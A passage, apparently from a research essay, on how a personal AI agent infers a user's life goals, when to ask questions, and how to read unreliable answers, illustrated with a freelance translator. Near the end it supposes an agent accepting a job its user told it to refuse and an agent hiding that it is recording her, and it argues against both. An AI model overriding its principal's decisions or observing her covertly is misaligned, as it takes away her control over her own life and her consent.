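The models could nearly always follow a rule once they had it, but they rarely learned one. Prompting recovered at most 15.5% of the gap between the default condition and being given the rule, and forcing them to ask recovered at most 14.1%. With the prompt alone, six of the eight models still asked almost nothing about standing rules. When forced to ask, MiniMax M2.7 still asked very few such questions, while the other seven models asked roughly one per session, or about two for every hidden rule. Only 6.0% to 10.4% of those questions matched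 a hidden rule.

The low hit rate comes partly from the study's design. Each simulated person has about 14 rules and, when asked about any other standing preference, replies that they have no strong preference. A real person has many more preferences, so some of the questions that missed might have drawn a useful answer, but real people don't always answer as clearly as the simulated ones. One of the researchers also checked 100 of the rules and found that in 19 cases the person's choices in earlier sessions had revealed the preference, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

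Standing preferences are also much narrower than life goals. A preference such as "I avoid crowded events" stays the same throughout the test and determines one right action. Retraining would affect Mara's rates, hours and savings. She may still be undecided about it, and no single action would show that the agent had understood her goal. An answer about that goal could be far more useful than one about crowds, but an agent that doesn't ask about crowds unprompted is unlikely to ask about the goal.

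The eight models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the evidence on these newer models is about questions asked to complete the current task. Both asked more than other models in *PersonaCUABench*, though agents there often asked only for confirmation. On tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review the action first and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, found a clearer improvement in simulated customer service. On telecom problems, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A model that asks good questions about a phone contract may also ask good ones about a person's plans for next year, but these tests reward only answers that the current task needs.

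### Asking only when one plan can't serve every possibility

Some questions are unnecessary because the agent can satisfy every hypothesis at once. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to handle wishes that people don't mention because they expect any plan to fulfil them. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. They also want to see the city centre, but don't say so because they think every route goes through it. The agent knows about the metro, which could take them under the centre without their seeing it.

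The city centre is a bottleneck in the tourist's picture of the city, meaning that every path from the start to the goal passes through it. In the agent's picture it isn't one. The method looks for such differences:

1. The agent starts with a set of pictures of the world that the person might have.
2. In each picture, it tests every place by attaching a penalty larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, there is a way round that place, so it isn't a bottleneck.
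3. It pools the bottlenecks from all the pictures into one list of things the person may silently want.
4. Using its own picture, it finds the largest combinations from the list that it can achieve on the way to the goal. It starts with the whole list and drops items one by one until a plan exists.
5. It asks about the items that appear in none of these combinations, because it can't reach them. If the person wants one, no plan will satisfy them. If they don't, the item comes off the list.
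6. If one plan can achieve everything still on the list, the agent carries it out without another question. Otherwise it asks about reachable items that don't fit together, in the order that should need the fewest questions.

Tulli and colleagues prove that starting with the unreachable items never raises the expected number of questions. The agent can't know whether a satisfactory plan exists until it has settled them, so it gains nothing by postponing those questions.

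Tests in small grid worlds compared the method with asking about every bottleneck. In a maze with 64 positions, the method reduced the average number of questions from 11.6 to 3.2. In a 64-position layout of four connected rooms, both approaches averaged 3.2 questions. The computation for 64 positions took about five minutes, which suggests that the method would need shortcuts before it could handle anything like a person's career.

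In a study with 54 people, one robot asked about every location or action, which took 22 questions in a tour-guide scenario and five in an office scenario. The other asked a single question that the algorithm had picked. Overall, 68.5% of participants would rather have bought the robot that asked one question. Nearly a third preferred the other robot, perhaps because its questions reassured them. The method assumes that people always answer correctly, but participants made about four mistakes each.

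The method finds unstated wishes within a task whose goal the agent knows. Mara's agent doesn't know her goal, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose all her clients have come through a translators' association whose meetings she enjoys. She would never think to tell the agent that she wants to keep attending, because she believes she has to attend to find clients. An agent that finds clients online should leave her meeting evenings free if it can, and ask about them only if a client needs her at those times. Similarly, as long as some work would suit all three of her possible goals (a house, retraining and an agency), the agent can pursue that work first and put off asking which goal is hers.

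### Testing without a question

**Waiting for a revealing choice** takes none of Mara's attention. If a client offers her a month of full-time weekday work, the agent may learn as much from her response as it would from asking the weekday question. Most of her choices won't help the agent distinguish between the three goals, so it needs to know beforehand which choice to wait for.

Suppose there is an even chance that such a choice comes up before the agent has to decide. If the agent can't ask later, waiting is worth half of 2.13, or about 1.07, and is better than asking now only if the harm from an interruption is greater than 1.07. If it can still ask at the deadline, waiting is better, because half the time it won't need to ask. The agent should ask at once if delay does harm, for example because good contracts are going to other translators, or if Mara may be hard to reach by the deadline.

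**Offering two drafts** lets the agent test its hypotheses through work that Mara needs anyway. The agent could write one pitch that offers publishers her full working week and another that offers two days. This takes the agent some effort and Mara a few minutes to read. It works better than asking her when she would have to approve a pitch in any case, or when she can recognise what suits her but couldn't describe it. The drafts should differ only in the hours offered. If one is also better written, she may choose it for its style rather than because it fits her goal. If she is undecided, reading the drafts may also influence the goal the agent is trying to infer.

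Coding agents already stop to consult people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why its coding agent, Claude Code, does this. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the figures don't show how often the user's choice revealed anything about what they were working towards.

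**Taking a small reversible step** gives the agent evidence from experience, which can help when Mara can't predict how she would feel about working every weekday. If she agrees, the agent could arrange a one-month trial of those hours before looking for a two-year contract. Even if the trial revealed her goal with certainty, it would raise the expected result only to 6.5, which is 1.37 more than the weekday question achieves. So the trial is the better test only if its burden on her exceeds the question's by less than 1.37. If she does want to retrain, losing a month of courses could easily be a bigger burden than that.

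The agent also has to judge correctly whether it can undo the step. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can restore an earlier version. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer. Sounding out a publisher can't be undone either, because the publisher will remember that Mara was available, so saving a draft or holding a date in a calendar is a safer experiment.

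### What an interruption costs

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the burden of questions instead of assuming it. In their formula, each question adds 1 to the burden score, plus up to 1 if it is hard to read and up to 1 if it is avoidable, for example because the person has already answered it or the agent could look it up. A language model rates both difficulty and avoidability. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidability explained nearly all of this, and the length of the questions hardly mattered. Mara would probably mind a long question about her plans less than a short one about languages she has already listed.

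They also limited how many questions eight models could ask in customer-service tasks. Without a limit, the models averaged 2.84 questions per session.

| Limit per session | Fall in attention cost | Task score lost, in points out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

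The third and later questions add much less than the first. The best limit on the number of questions also depended on the model. Under one assumed penalty for taking up the person's attention, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. However, the customers were simulated, and the annotators only read the conversations.

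Agents also take into account how busy the person is. *LHAW*, a 2026 benchmark of long tasks with missing details, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 under two instructions. One said it could ask a supervisor, and the other said it should disturb a busy executive only to avoid a factual failure. With the executive, it gained more from each question but reached only 56% of the tasks' checkpoints, compared with 64.9% with the supervisor. An agent that believes Mara is always too busy would likewise gain more from each question but get less done, and it might never ask about her goal.

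Small user studies show that timing matters and that people disagree about it. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players testing a game assistant complained that it interrupted them, although they rarely objected to the help itself. The assistant gave unrequested advice, which may annoy people more than a question does. *EgoAsk* (2026) tested a household robot that learned where people keep things. One participant enjoyed chatting while tidying and felt more interrupted by questions afterwards, but others preferred to answer afterwards. One wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. Because preferences differ, Mara's agent can ask her once when she likes to talk about plans and keep its less urgent questions for then.

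Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a door lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. In two of every three decisions, the assistant's recommendation broke a requirement stated in the instructions, for instance by proposing a lock that would arrive a week too late.

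People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. They were most likely to accept a fault when a question had covered that part of the decision. Their recommendations fit their stated preferences better, so some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, but not where a recommendation broke a requirement. If the agent asks Mara about her weekdays and then finds her a contract, she may check its working hours less carefully because they have just discussed them. The agent should recheck those terms and point out anything that conflicts with what she has said.

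### When to stop

The basic rule, which Dong and colleagues use, is to stop asking when no available question would improve the expected result by more than the interruption would reduce it. When the agent should stop asking Mara depends on her answer to the weekday question. If she says "yes", the agent will choose the short jobs, and even perfect knowledge of her goal would improve the expected result by only 0.85. If she says "no", the agent is about to choose the contract, which would be a bad mistake if she wants to retrain, and perfect knowledge would improve the expected result by 1.73. If each interruption reduces the result by 1, the agent should stop after a "yes" without looking for another question.

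The oversized-job question was worth nothing before she answered the first question, but after a "no" it is worth 0.41, because her answer could show early enough that she wants an agency and would do better with short jobs. The agent still shouldn't ask it if the penalty for asking is 1, but should if the penalty is 0.3. An agent that looks only one question ahead, as in the procedure of Dong and colleagues, can therefore stop too early when two questions are useful only together.

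The rule also depends on the model's estimates, which can be poor. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that compared a question's estimated information with the attention it would demand. It didn't reduce the agents' demands on attention, and the task score fell by two points. Because it measured information rather than the effect on the final choice, it could approve questions like the one about the oversized job. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced those demands by only 16%. A fixed limit worked more reliably, so a sensible agent would use the calculation to choose its questions and a limit to protect Mara if the calculation is wrong.

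An agent that stops asking can save its remaining questions for later. Wang and colleagues have their agent keep an unasked question and reassess its value at later tasks, but drop one that the user has refused to answer. If a colleague offers Mara a share in a translation business next spring, the question about the oversized job may be the first one worth asking.

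## How principals answer, and how to read their answers

The calculations so far have assumed that when Mara says she would refuse the contract, she means it and is right. But people also say "yes" to be agreeable, or because a statement flatters them and is hard to deny. They say "no" to things that are true but private, and they answer when they don't know. An agent can allow for each of these problems, but it has to identify which one it faces, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

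### Descriptions that would fit anyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a trick played on 39 psychology students who had asked to take a personality test. They filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading, and the hopes and ambitions of their ideal person. A week later, each student received the same typed personality sketch with their own name on it. Most of its 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book.

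The Barnum effect is the tendency to take a vague description as uniquely one's own. In one study, 39 students accepted an average of 10.2 statements in a sketch as true of themselves. They rated the whole sketch 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, according to *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985). Twenty-eight of them accepted the statement "Security is one of your major goals in life". If Mara's agent told her the same thing and she replied "yes, exactly", the agent would learn almost nothing about what she is saving for.

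The students' ratings of the test were an even worse guide. All but one gave it 4 or 5 out of 5, and the ratings had no significant relation to how many statements each student had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Mara could likewise praise her agent's insight while disagreeing with much of what it had inferred.

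Forer concluded that people's overall verdicts on a description of themselves mislead more than their judgements of single statements. The agent should therefore ask about one claim at a time, and choose claims that would be false of many other people. For a freelancer, "you want to stop working on weekdays by next autumn" is a better claim to test than "you want more security", which would fit most freelancers.

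Some of Tempo's participants reacted much as the students did. Sapkota and colleagues report that several accepted strivings without checking the evidence because they found what the system said validating. Tempo inferred that one participant was pursuing a sense of purpose through civic contribution, by mentoring others and following development strategies for their home country. The participant replied, "How the hell did it even know this".

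The two parts of this striving should be treated differently. Many people would agree that they seek a sense of purpose, but far fewer follow their home country's development strategies, so Tempo needed information about this person to write the second part. Enthusiasm for the first part doesn't confirm the second. If Mara's agent says, "You want a secure life, which is why you're saving for a house", her "yes" may apply only to wanting a secure life.

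A warm reply that adds nothing is a warning sign. If Mara instead says, "Yes, I went to see two flats on Sunday", the agent has learned a fact it can weigh under each hypothesis, which matters more than her agreement. Sapkota and colleagues found that showing participants the behaviour behind a striving helped them question the striving, but only if they looked at the behaviour. The agent can make Mara more likely to look by putting the evidence in the question: "You looked up mortgage rates in March and again in May. Was that for yourself or for a translation?"

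The agent should also keep a dated record of Mara's original answer. Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked 32 of the students to write down from memory how they had rated the sketch. Sixteen had given it the top rating, but only eight remembered doing so, and nobody remembered a higher rating than they had given. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. If Mara gives up on the house, she may sincerely remember always doubting it, so the record is better evidence of what she wanted in March than her recollection in June.

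### When "yes" is a habit

Suppose that 30% of the time, Mara says "yes" to whatever the agent asks because she is busy or wants to be agreeable, and the other 70% of the time she answers as before. If she is saving for a house, the chance that she says she would refuse the contract is now 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. It is 0.86 if she wants to retrain and 0.72 if she wants an agency.

A "yes" now raises the probability of retraining from 0.30 to only 0.44, compared with 0.59 if she always meant what she said. It also leaves the agent slightly less certain overall than before it asked. Yes-saying doesn't weaken the evidence from a "no", which still raises the probability of the house to 0.76. It makes "no" rarer by the same proportion under every goal, so the change cancels out when the agent applies Bayes' rule.

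This gives the agent a reason to word its questions so that the hypothesis it favours predicts a "no". The agent currently favours the house, and someone saving for a house would probably not refuse the contract, so "Would you refuse it?" is already the right way round. Asking whether she would *accept* the contract seems equivalent, and it would be if she always meant what she said. With yes-saying, the two questions differ:

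| | "Would you refuse it?" | "Would you accept it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that supports the house | No | Yes |
| Probability of the house after that answer | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Information gain | 0.16 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Value of the question for choosing between the contract and short jobs | 1.49 | 1.19 |

Without yes-saying, both questions would be worth 2.13. With it, the question about accepting is slightly more informative but less useful. If Mara wants to retrain and says "yes" to that question out of habit, she ends up in a contract that does her great harm. If she says "yes" out of habit to the question about refusing, she carries on with short jobs, which are never worth less than 3. She may miss a good contract this way, so after a "yes" to the question about refusing, the agent should ask what would put her off a contract before it turns one down.

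An agent can detect yes-saying by asking the reverse question on another day. If Mara says she would refuse two years of full weekdays and also says she would welcome them, the agent should give little weight to either answer. It can also check how often she agrees to a plan and then does something else. The 30% figure is invented, and her real rate may vary. If, for instance, she says "yes" out of habit more often when she is undecided about retraining, the effect no longer cancels out, and a "no" becomes harder to interpret too.

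### Questions that bring out the expected answer

A question can also change what a person says about themselves. *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978), one of the studies on extroverts that Klayman and Ha reviewed, measured what happened when people asked someone their one-sided questions.

Forty students each interviewed a student they didn't know to find out how well that person matched a description of either an extrovert or an introvert. The interviewers had no reason to think that the description would fit. Each chose 12 questions from a list of 26, and those testing for extroversion chose more questions that people would normally ask a known extrovert. Twelve judges, who didn't know what the interviewers had been testing, then listened to recordings of only the answers. They rated the students tested for extroversion as more extroverted, confident,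 poised and energetic than those tested for introversion.

Snyder and Swann then tried to get people to choose more balanced questions. They told some participants that only 7 of the 30 members of the other person's student society were extroverts, and others that 23 were. Both groups understood the difference but chose much the same questions. Offering a $25 prize for the most revealing set of questions didn't help either. The researchers gave the prize to one of only two participants who had planned equal numbers of extrovert and introvert questions.

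Later work gave a more favorable picture of how people choose questions. As Klayman and Ha noted, people mostly chose informative questions when researchers offered them. Snyder and Swann's list had only five neutral questions, so anyone choosing 12 had to include at least seven slanted ones. Other research found less bias when researchers told people to look through all the evidence before weighing each piece. But these results are only about how people choose questions, and one-sided questions still affect the answers.

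Mara's agent could make this mistake by asking, "What kind of house would suit you?" Most people can describe a house they would like, even if they are saving for something else. If she mentions a garden and a quiet street, the agent may think it has learned a lot about her plans when it has only learned her taste in houses. It should ask a matching question about each rival hypothesis, such as "If you went back to studying, what would you choose?" If she can describe a house in detail but has no idea what she would study, that is some evidence that she wants the house. If she can describe both equally well, the agent has learned little about which she wants.

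The question can also mislead anyone who hears it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that listeners assume a questioner has grounds for asking, and so treat a leading question as evidence about the person who answers. Similarly, if an agent saves only "discussed her future house" to memory, in a later session it may treat the note as evidence that Mara raised the subject. The record should include the question and who brought up the topic.

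Repeated questioning could even change the goal. In other experiments, people who answered questions about mainly introverted or mainly extroverted events in their lives came to see themselves more that way. An agent that asks about houses every month may find Mara increasingly certain that she wants one, so it shouldn't count each answer as independent support.

### Correction or deference

People sometimes change their answer when an agent shows them its evidence. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, studied this with 20 employees of one large organisation. Their system, ASPECT, builds a profile of how a person communicates at work, which an AI agent could use to write in that person's style.

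For each participant, a language model searched 90 days of meeting transcripts and messages for examples of 23 traits, such as talkativeness and humour. It then used the examples to rate 92 statements from an established questionnaire, such as "I like to talk a lot", on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants rated themselves on the same statements before seeing the model's ratings. They then compared the two sets of ratings, which were shown with the model's reasons and excerpts from their conversations.

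The ratings were identical for 24% of the statements and differed by 1.39 points on average. The researchers classified what participants decided in 411 reviews of single traits:

| Participant's decision | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the model from the start | 141 |
| Defended their own rating | 142 |
| Settled on something in between | 42 |
| Adopted the model's rating | 31 |
| Unclear or not mentioned | 55 |

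By these figures, participants moved towards the model in 73 reviews, about a third of the cases where they clearly disagreed with it at first. Another passage in the paper gives the number of compromises as 99, so the true share may be larger.

Shang and colleagues think that many of these changes corrected biased self-ratings, and some of the comments support this. One participant saw excerpts from tense meetings and recalled having felt "really uneasy at the time", a memory that wasn't in the transcript. Another had denied making people laugh, then saw examples of it.

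Other changes look more like deference. After seeing examples of their structured communication, one participant wondered whether they had been "a little harsh on myself", and another said they would "bump myself up". But the model rated participants as more structured than they rated themselves by an average of 1.39 points, apparently without rating anyone lower. Its ratings also did not identify the people who considered themselves most structured (the correlation was −0.16). These participants were therefore accepting a flattering rating that the model gave to nearly everyone. The researchers note that people edit their work messages, which makes them look more organised than they may be.

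The study can't show how much was correction, because nobody received deliberately false ratings. If participants had moved towards false ratings just as often, deference would be the better explanation. Some of the initial agreement is also less impressive than it looks. The model gave a low rating by default when it found no examples of a trait such as anger, and participants naturally agreed that they didn't lose their temper at work.

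Self-ratings weren't a reliable standard either. In a second test, participants ranked three replies to each of ten workplace situations by how well they matched their own style. They ranked the reply based on ASPECT's profile first 42.5% of the time, a generic reply 32.5%, and the reply based on their self-ratings 25%. The profile-based replies also drew on excerpts from real conversations, so the model's ratings may not explain the result, but people's self-descriptions clearly left out a lot.

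Suppose Mara says she is saving for a house. The agent shows her that she has looked up four courses this month and no properties, and she says, "I suppose I do want to retrain." If she adds that she has already written to one of the colleges, the agent has probably helped her correct herself. If she adds nothing, she may only be repeating the agent's evidence. The agent has already counted those searches, so it would count them twice if it treated her reply as new evidence.

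As in ASPECT, the agent should get Mara's own answer before showing her any evidence. It can then show her the searches and ask what they were for, without offering its interpretation, and record both answers. It should let her explain the difference, because the searches may have been for a client. One of ASPECT's participants accepted that they dominated meetings but said, "part of my job is to direct the conversation".

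### Accurate but unwelcome

A person may also object to an inference because it is right. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories about their identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Most participants rated 12 inferences, six that they chose themselves and six that the system chose as especially sensitive.

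Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate, and were mostly curious rather than upset. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Surprise made a large difference:

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
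| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One participant read the system's inference that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but hadn't expected the system to work it out from her conversations. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences they considered accurate and 22 they considered wrong. They also thought that 23 of the accurate inferences weren't useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

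Suppose the agent asks Mara whether she plans to give up translation. If she is saving for a house or wants an agency, she truthfully says "no". If she means to retrain, there is a 40% chance that she also says "no", because she doesn't want clients to find out. After a "no", the probability that she means to retrain is 0.15. An agent that fully believed her denial would set it to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again, even if she did mean to retrain.

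The 40% is invented, and the study doesn't show how often discomfort leads people to deny something true, because participants were rating inferences, not answering an agent. But it does suggest a remedy. Participants wanted to correct some inferences and accepted others as long as the system restricted their use. Monteiro and colleagues argue that systems should offer both options. Mara could then answer "that's wrong" or "I'd rather you didn't use that", and wouldn't have to deny a goal to stop the agent from using it. If she chooses the second, the agent should respect it and not take it as confirmation that she has the goal.

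The agent should also tell Mara who will see her answer. Participants' average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to take actions. Mara may speak freely about retraining to an agent that keeps her answer private but say little to one that might pass it to a job site.

Participants also rejected inferences drawn from material they had supplied for a task. The system took a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, and it mistook brainstorming for a course for a lasting interest in acting. Most of the text in a translator's record will be material supplied for a task. When Mara says "no" to an inference drawn from it, the agent should look for other beliefs that rest on the same document, since they are probably wrong too.

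These were 18 people in the United States, most of them young and very familiar with AI, and they had chosen half of the inferences themselves because those stood out. So the figures don't show how accurate or uncomfortable a typical inference is. How surprising an inference feels also depends on how the agent introduces it. If the agent says, "You've mentioned evening courses three times, so I wondered about retraining," Mara can see where the idea came from and can dispute the evidence without discussing her plans.

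### When the principal doesn't know

Mara may answer honestly and still be unable to tell the agent everything that matters to her. In the study by Bond and colleagues, students left out nearly half of their objectives and rated the omitted ones as almost as important as those they had listed. The same thing happened in a case study of strategic decisions at a high-tech firm. So if Mara doesn't mention her father when the agent asks what matters to her, her silence is only weak evidence that he plays no part in her plans.

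However, participants identified the missing objectives from a list, so some of these may simply have sounded reasonable. Forer's students showed how readily people recognise themselves in what someone else has written. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) partly addresses this problem by testing ways to help people write longer lists themselves. Giving people the names of categories worked well, as did challenging them to do better while warning that important objectives were missing. Neither method lowered the quality of the objectives. Showing sample objectives helped less. The most effective help nearly doubled the average list, from about 6 objectives to 12, though people eventually recognised almost 20 as relevant.

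An agent can use both methods. After Mara says she wants money and free time, it could reply, "People usually leave out about half of what matters to them. Is there anything about your health, your family or where you live?" These categories remind her of parts of her life without suggesting what she wants from them. If she then mentions her father, the idea is more clearly hers than if she had picked "caring for a parent" from a list.

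Categories may not be enough for someone who can reject a goal but can't name a better one, like the Tempo participant who asked for a couple of options. That person's "no" was evidence against one striving but didn't favour any particular alternative. If Mara rejects the house and can't name a replacement, the agent should divide the house's probability among retraining, the agency, and goals that neither she nor the agent has thought of.

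Other participants recognised aims they hadn't put into words. One said the goals Tempo found were "so much in the background" that they never thought or talked about them explicitly. Another said Tempo used descriptions they would never have chosen but "should consider using in the future". The second reaction is harder to interpret, because the participant may have been adopting a new view of themselves as well as recognising aims they already had.

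Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, trained language models to help people who are still forming their wishes. They argue that asking "What kind of tone do you want?" fails when a writer doesn't yet know, while an essay that is far too emotional may show the writer that they want restraint. The training works as follows:

1. A language model takes a finished story, article or drawing and lists the specific requirements that it meets. It then makes these more general in stages and arranges them in a tree. One branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat".
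2. Another model plays a user who at first knows only the most general wishes. This simulated user can't ask for a cat before discovering that wish, but can say vaguely that the animal isn't right.
3. The user discovers a more specific wish when the assistant asks about it directly or produces something that satisfies it. Near misses also count towards discovery, since people learn from seeing what they don't want.
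4. The assistant earns one point for each wish that the user discovers and loses up to one point if its response is too long.
5. The researchers use these scores to select good responses for training, or to train the model on the scores directly.

They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations. On creative writing, the best version of Qwen scored 45.2% for discovering hidden wishes, compared with 39.0% when the untrained model was only told to help users discover what they wanted. The same instruction made Llama worse, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The most successful models alternated between offering several options and developing one of them. On technical writing, the best trained Llama model only matched the original.

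In one study, 75 people wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the version with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, only one more person gave the trained model such a rating than gave it to the original. The trained model's users were satisfied earlier in the conversation, and some felt that it had "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found the options overwhelming or rather standardised.

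People would say that a model had anticipated their thoughts if it uncovered a preference they already had, but they might also say so if it had given them a new one. In the simulation, every wish is in the tree before the conversation starts, so the assistant can only reveal it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may construct their wishes during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. Training an agent this way and then using it on life goals would reward it for leading Mara quickly to specific plans, and there would be no tree to check whether those plans had been hers.

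The method also assumes that people keep every wish they discover. The researchers found a real change of mind in only 4 of the 75 conversations, but the task took about 15 minutes on average. Over the months that an agent serves Mara, she could easily change her mind several times.

Not knowing affects the calculation differently from yes-saying. Suppose that 30% of the time Mara has no idea whether she would refuse the contract and is equally likely to say "yes" or "no". Both answers then lose some of their force:

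| How Mara answers | Retraining after "yes" (0.30 before) | House after "no" (0.50 before) |
|---|---|---|
| She always means it | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| She says "yes" out of habit 30% of the time | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| She guesses 30% of the time | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Changing the wording won't fix this. The agent should look for answers such as "something different, I'm not sure", or for choices that change when it lists the options in another order. It could then describe two or three possible working weeks two years from now, as different from each other as possible, and ask what is wrong with each. Her objections are likely to be more useful than her favourite, since she can reject a week for reasons the agent never suggested. If she chooses one, the agent should ask again a few weeks later with different examples and see whether she still prefers the same kind of week.

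### Knowing that someone is watching

An agent that relies on behaviour faces these problems too, because people also change what they do when they know it is recording them. During Tempo's week of observation, one participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp entirely. Sapkota and colleagues warn that a system may then infer who someone would like to be rather than who they are.

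This is less of a drawback for inferring long-term goals than it sounds, because a striving is what someone is trying to do. A person who works harder under observation may be revealing an aim that their ordinary habits hide, or may just want to look diligent. The participant who blocked WhatsApp is even harder to interpret, since they could have been trying to concentrate or to keep friends' messages out of the record.

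A few participants said they became less aware of the recording during the week, and one forgot about it altogether and asked about privacy only afterwards. If Mara's behaviour changes after the first few days, the agent should give more weight to the later period. It should never make itself less noticeable to get more natural behaviour, because she would then reveal things she no longer remembers agreeing to share. Reminding her that the agent is recording may make her more guarded, but it lets her decide what the agent sees.

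The agent also has to expect gaps in what it observes. One of ASPECT's participants said that colleagues chatted informally for five minutes before the recording of a meeting started, so the model had data only from the formal part. Mara might look at houses on her phone because she feels silly doing it in front of her agent. The lack of property searches on her laptop would then be better evidence of what she is willing to show the agent than of whether she wants a house.

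## Acting on an inferred goal without taking over the choice

Suppose that after several months Mara's agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to the house, 0.03 to retraining and 0.02 to the agency. A bank then offers her a well-paid two-year contract with no free weekdays, and she tells the agent to turn it down. Her instruction conflicts with the goal the agent has inferred.

Her refusal is evidence about that goal. If the agent uses the same figures as for the hypothetical question, the probability of the house falls to 0.73 and that of retraining rises to 0.18. But the contract's expected worth is still 5.4, compared with 3 for short jobs, so an agent that always took the action with the highest expected worth would accept it against her instructions.

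The contract isn't worth 10 to everyone who is saving for a house. Someone who is saving for one and still refuses the contract probably has a reason, and the contract is worth less to them. But even if the agent's figures are right, it shouldn't accept the contract for Mara, because it is her working life and she is free to turn down a job that would have suited her.

### What the published rules allow

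Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should pay attention to users' autonomy as well as their final goals, and that users have a right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it that way. Claude should also care about the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. And it shouldn't do a weaker version of a task without telling the user why. That rule would forbid Mara's agent from sending the bank a half-hearted refusal that kept the offer open.

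OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that limits this judgment. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its user didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI therefore wants GPT to consider how the user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think again, and to raise these points when appropriate. GPT might predict that someone would regret sending an angry email, for example, but it shouldn't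 treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, proposed a narrower standard in 2024 called "do what I mean and check". An AI system's main aim would be to follow its principal's instructions as they were meant, and to check before acting if the meaning was unclear or the action could have large effects. Herd was thinking of systems far more capable than a personal assistant, and argued that this aim would be easier to get right than a full set of human values, partly because people could correct misunderstandings along the way.

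Under any of these approaches, Mara's agent should turn the bank down, perhaps after reminding her once that the contract would have paid for much of a deposit. The approaches differ more when she hasn't given an instruction. An inferred goal can give Claude or GPT a reason to bring up something she didn't ask about, while under Herd's standard it would mainly help the agent understand what she meant by "find more clients".

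They also differ on when the agent should check with the user. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when there is "genuine ambiguity", and they count unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI wants GPT to check when it expects the user might not endorse a request on reflection. Both conditions depend on the model's own estimate, so a model that is confident it understands Mara has less reason to ask her. Herd's condition about large effects depends less on that estimate.

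All of these describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges, in a line quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and Carlsmith give a similar warning about Claude. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Refusing the bank's contract is an easy case because Mara has said what she wants. It is harder to say what the agent may do before she has said anything.

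### Why an uncertain agent should defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows how uncertainty about a person's wishes can give a robot a reason to let them stop it. The robot can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it intends and let them decide whether to switch it off.

Let U be what the action is worth to the person, compared with not taking it. The robot has only probabilities for U, but the person knows it and stops the robot whenever U is negative. The robot's expected gain from letting the person decide is

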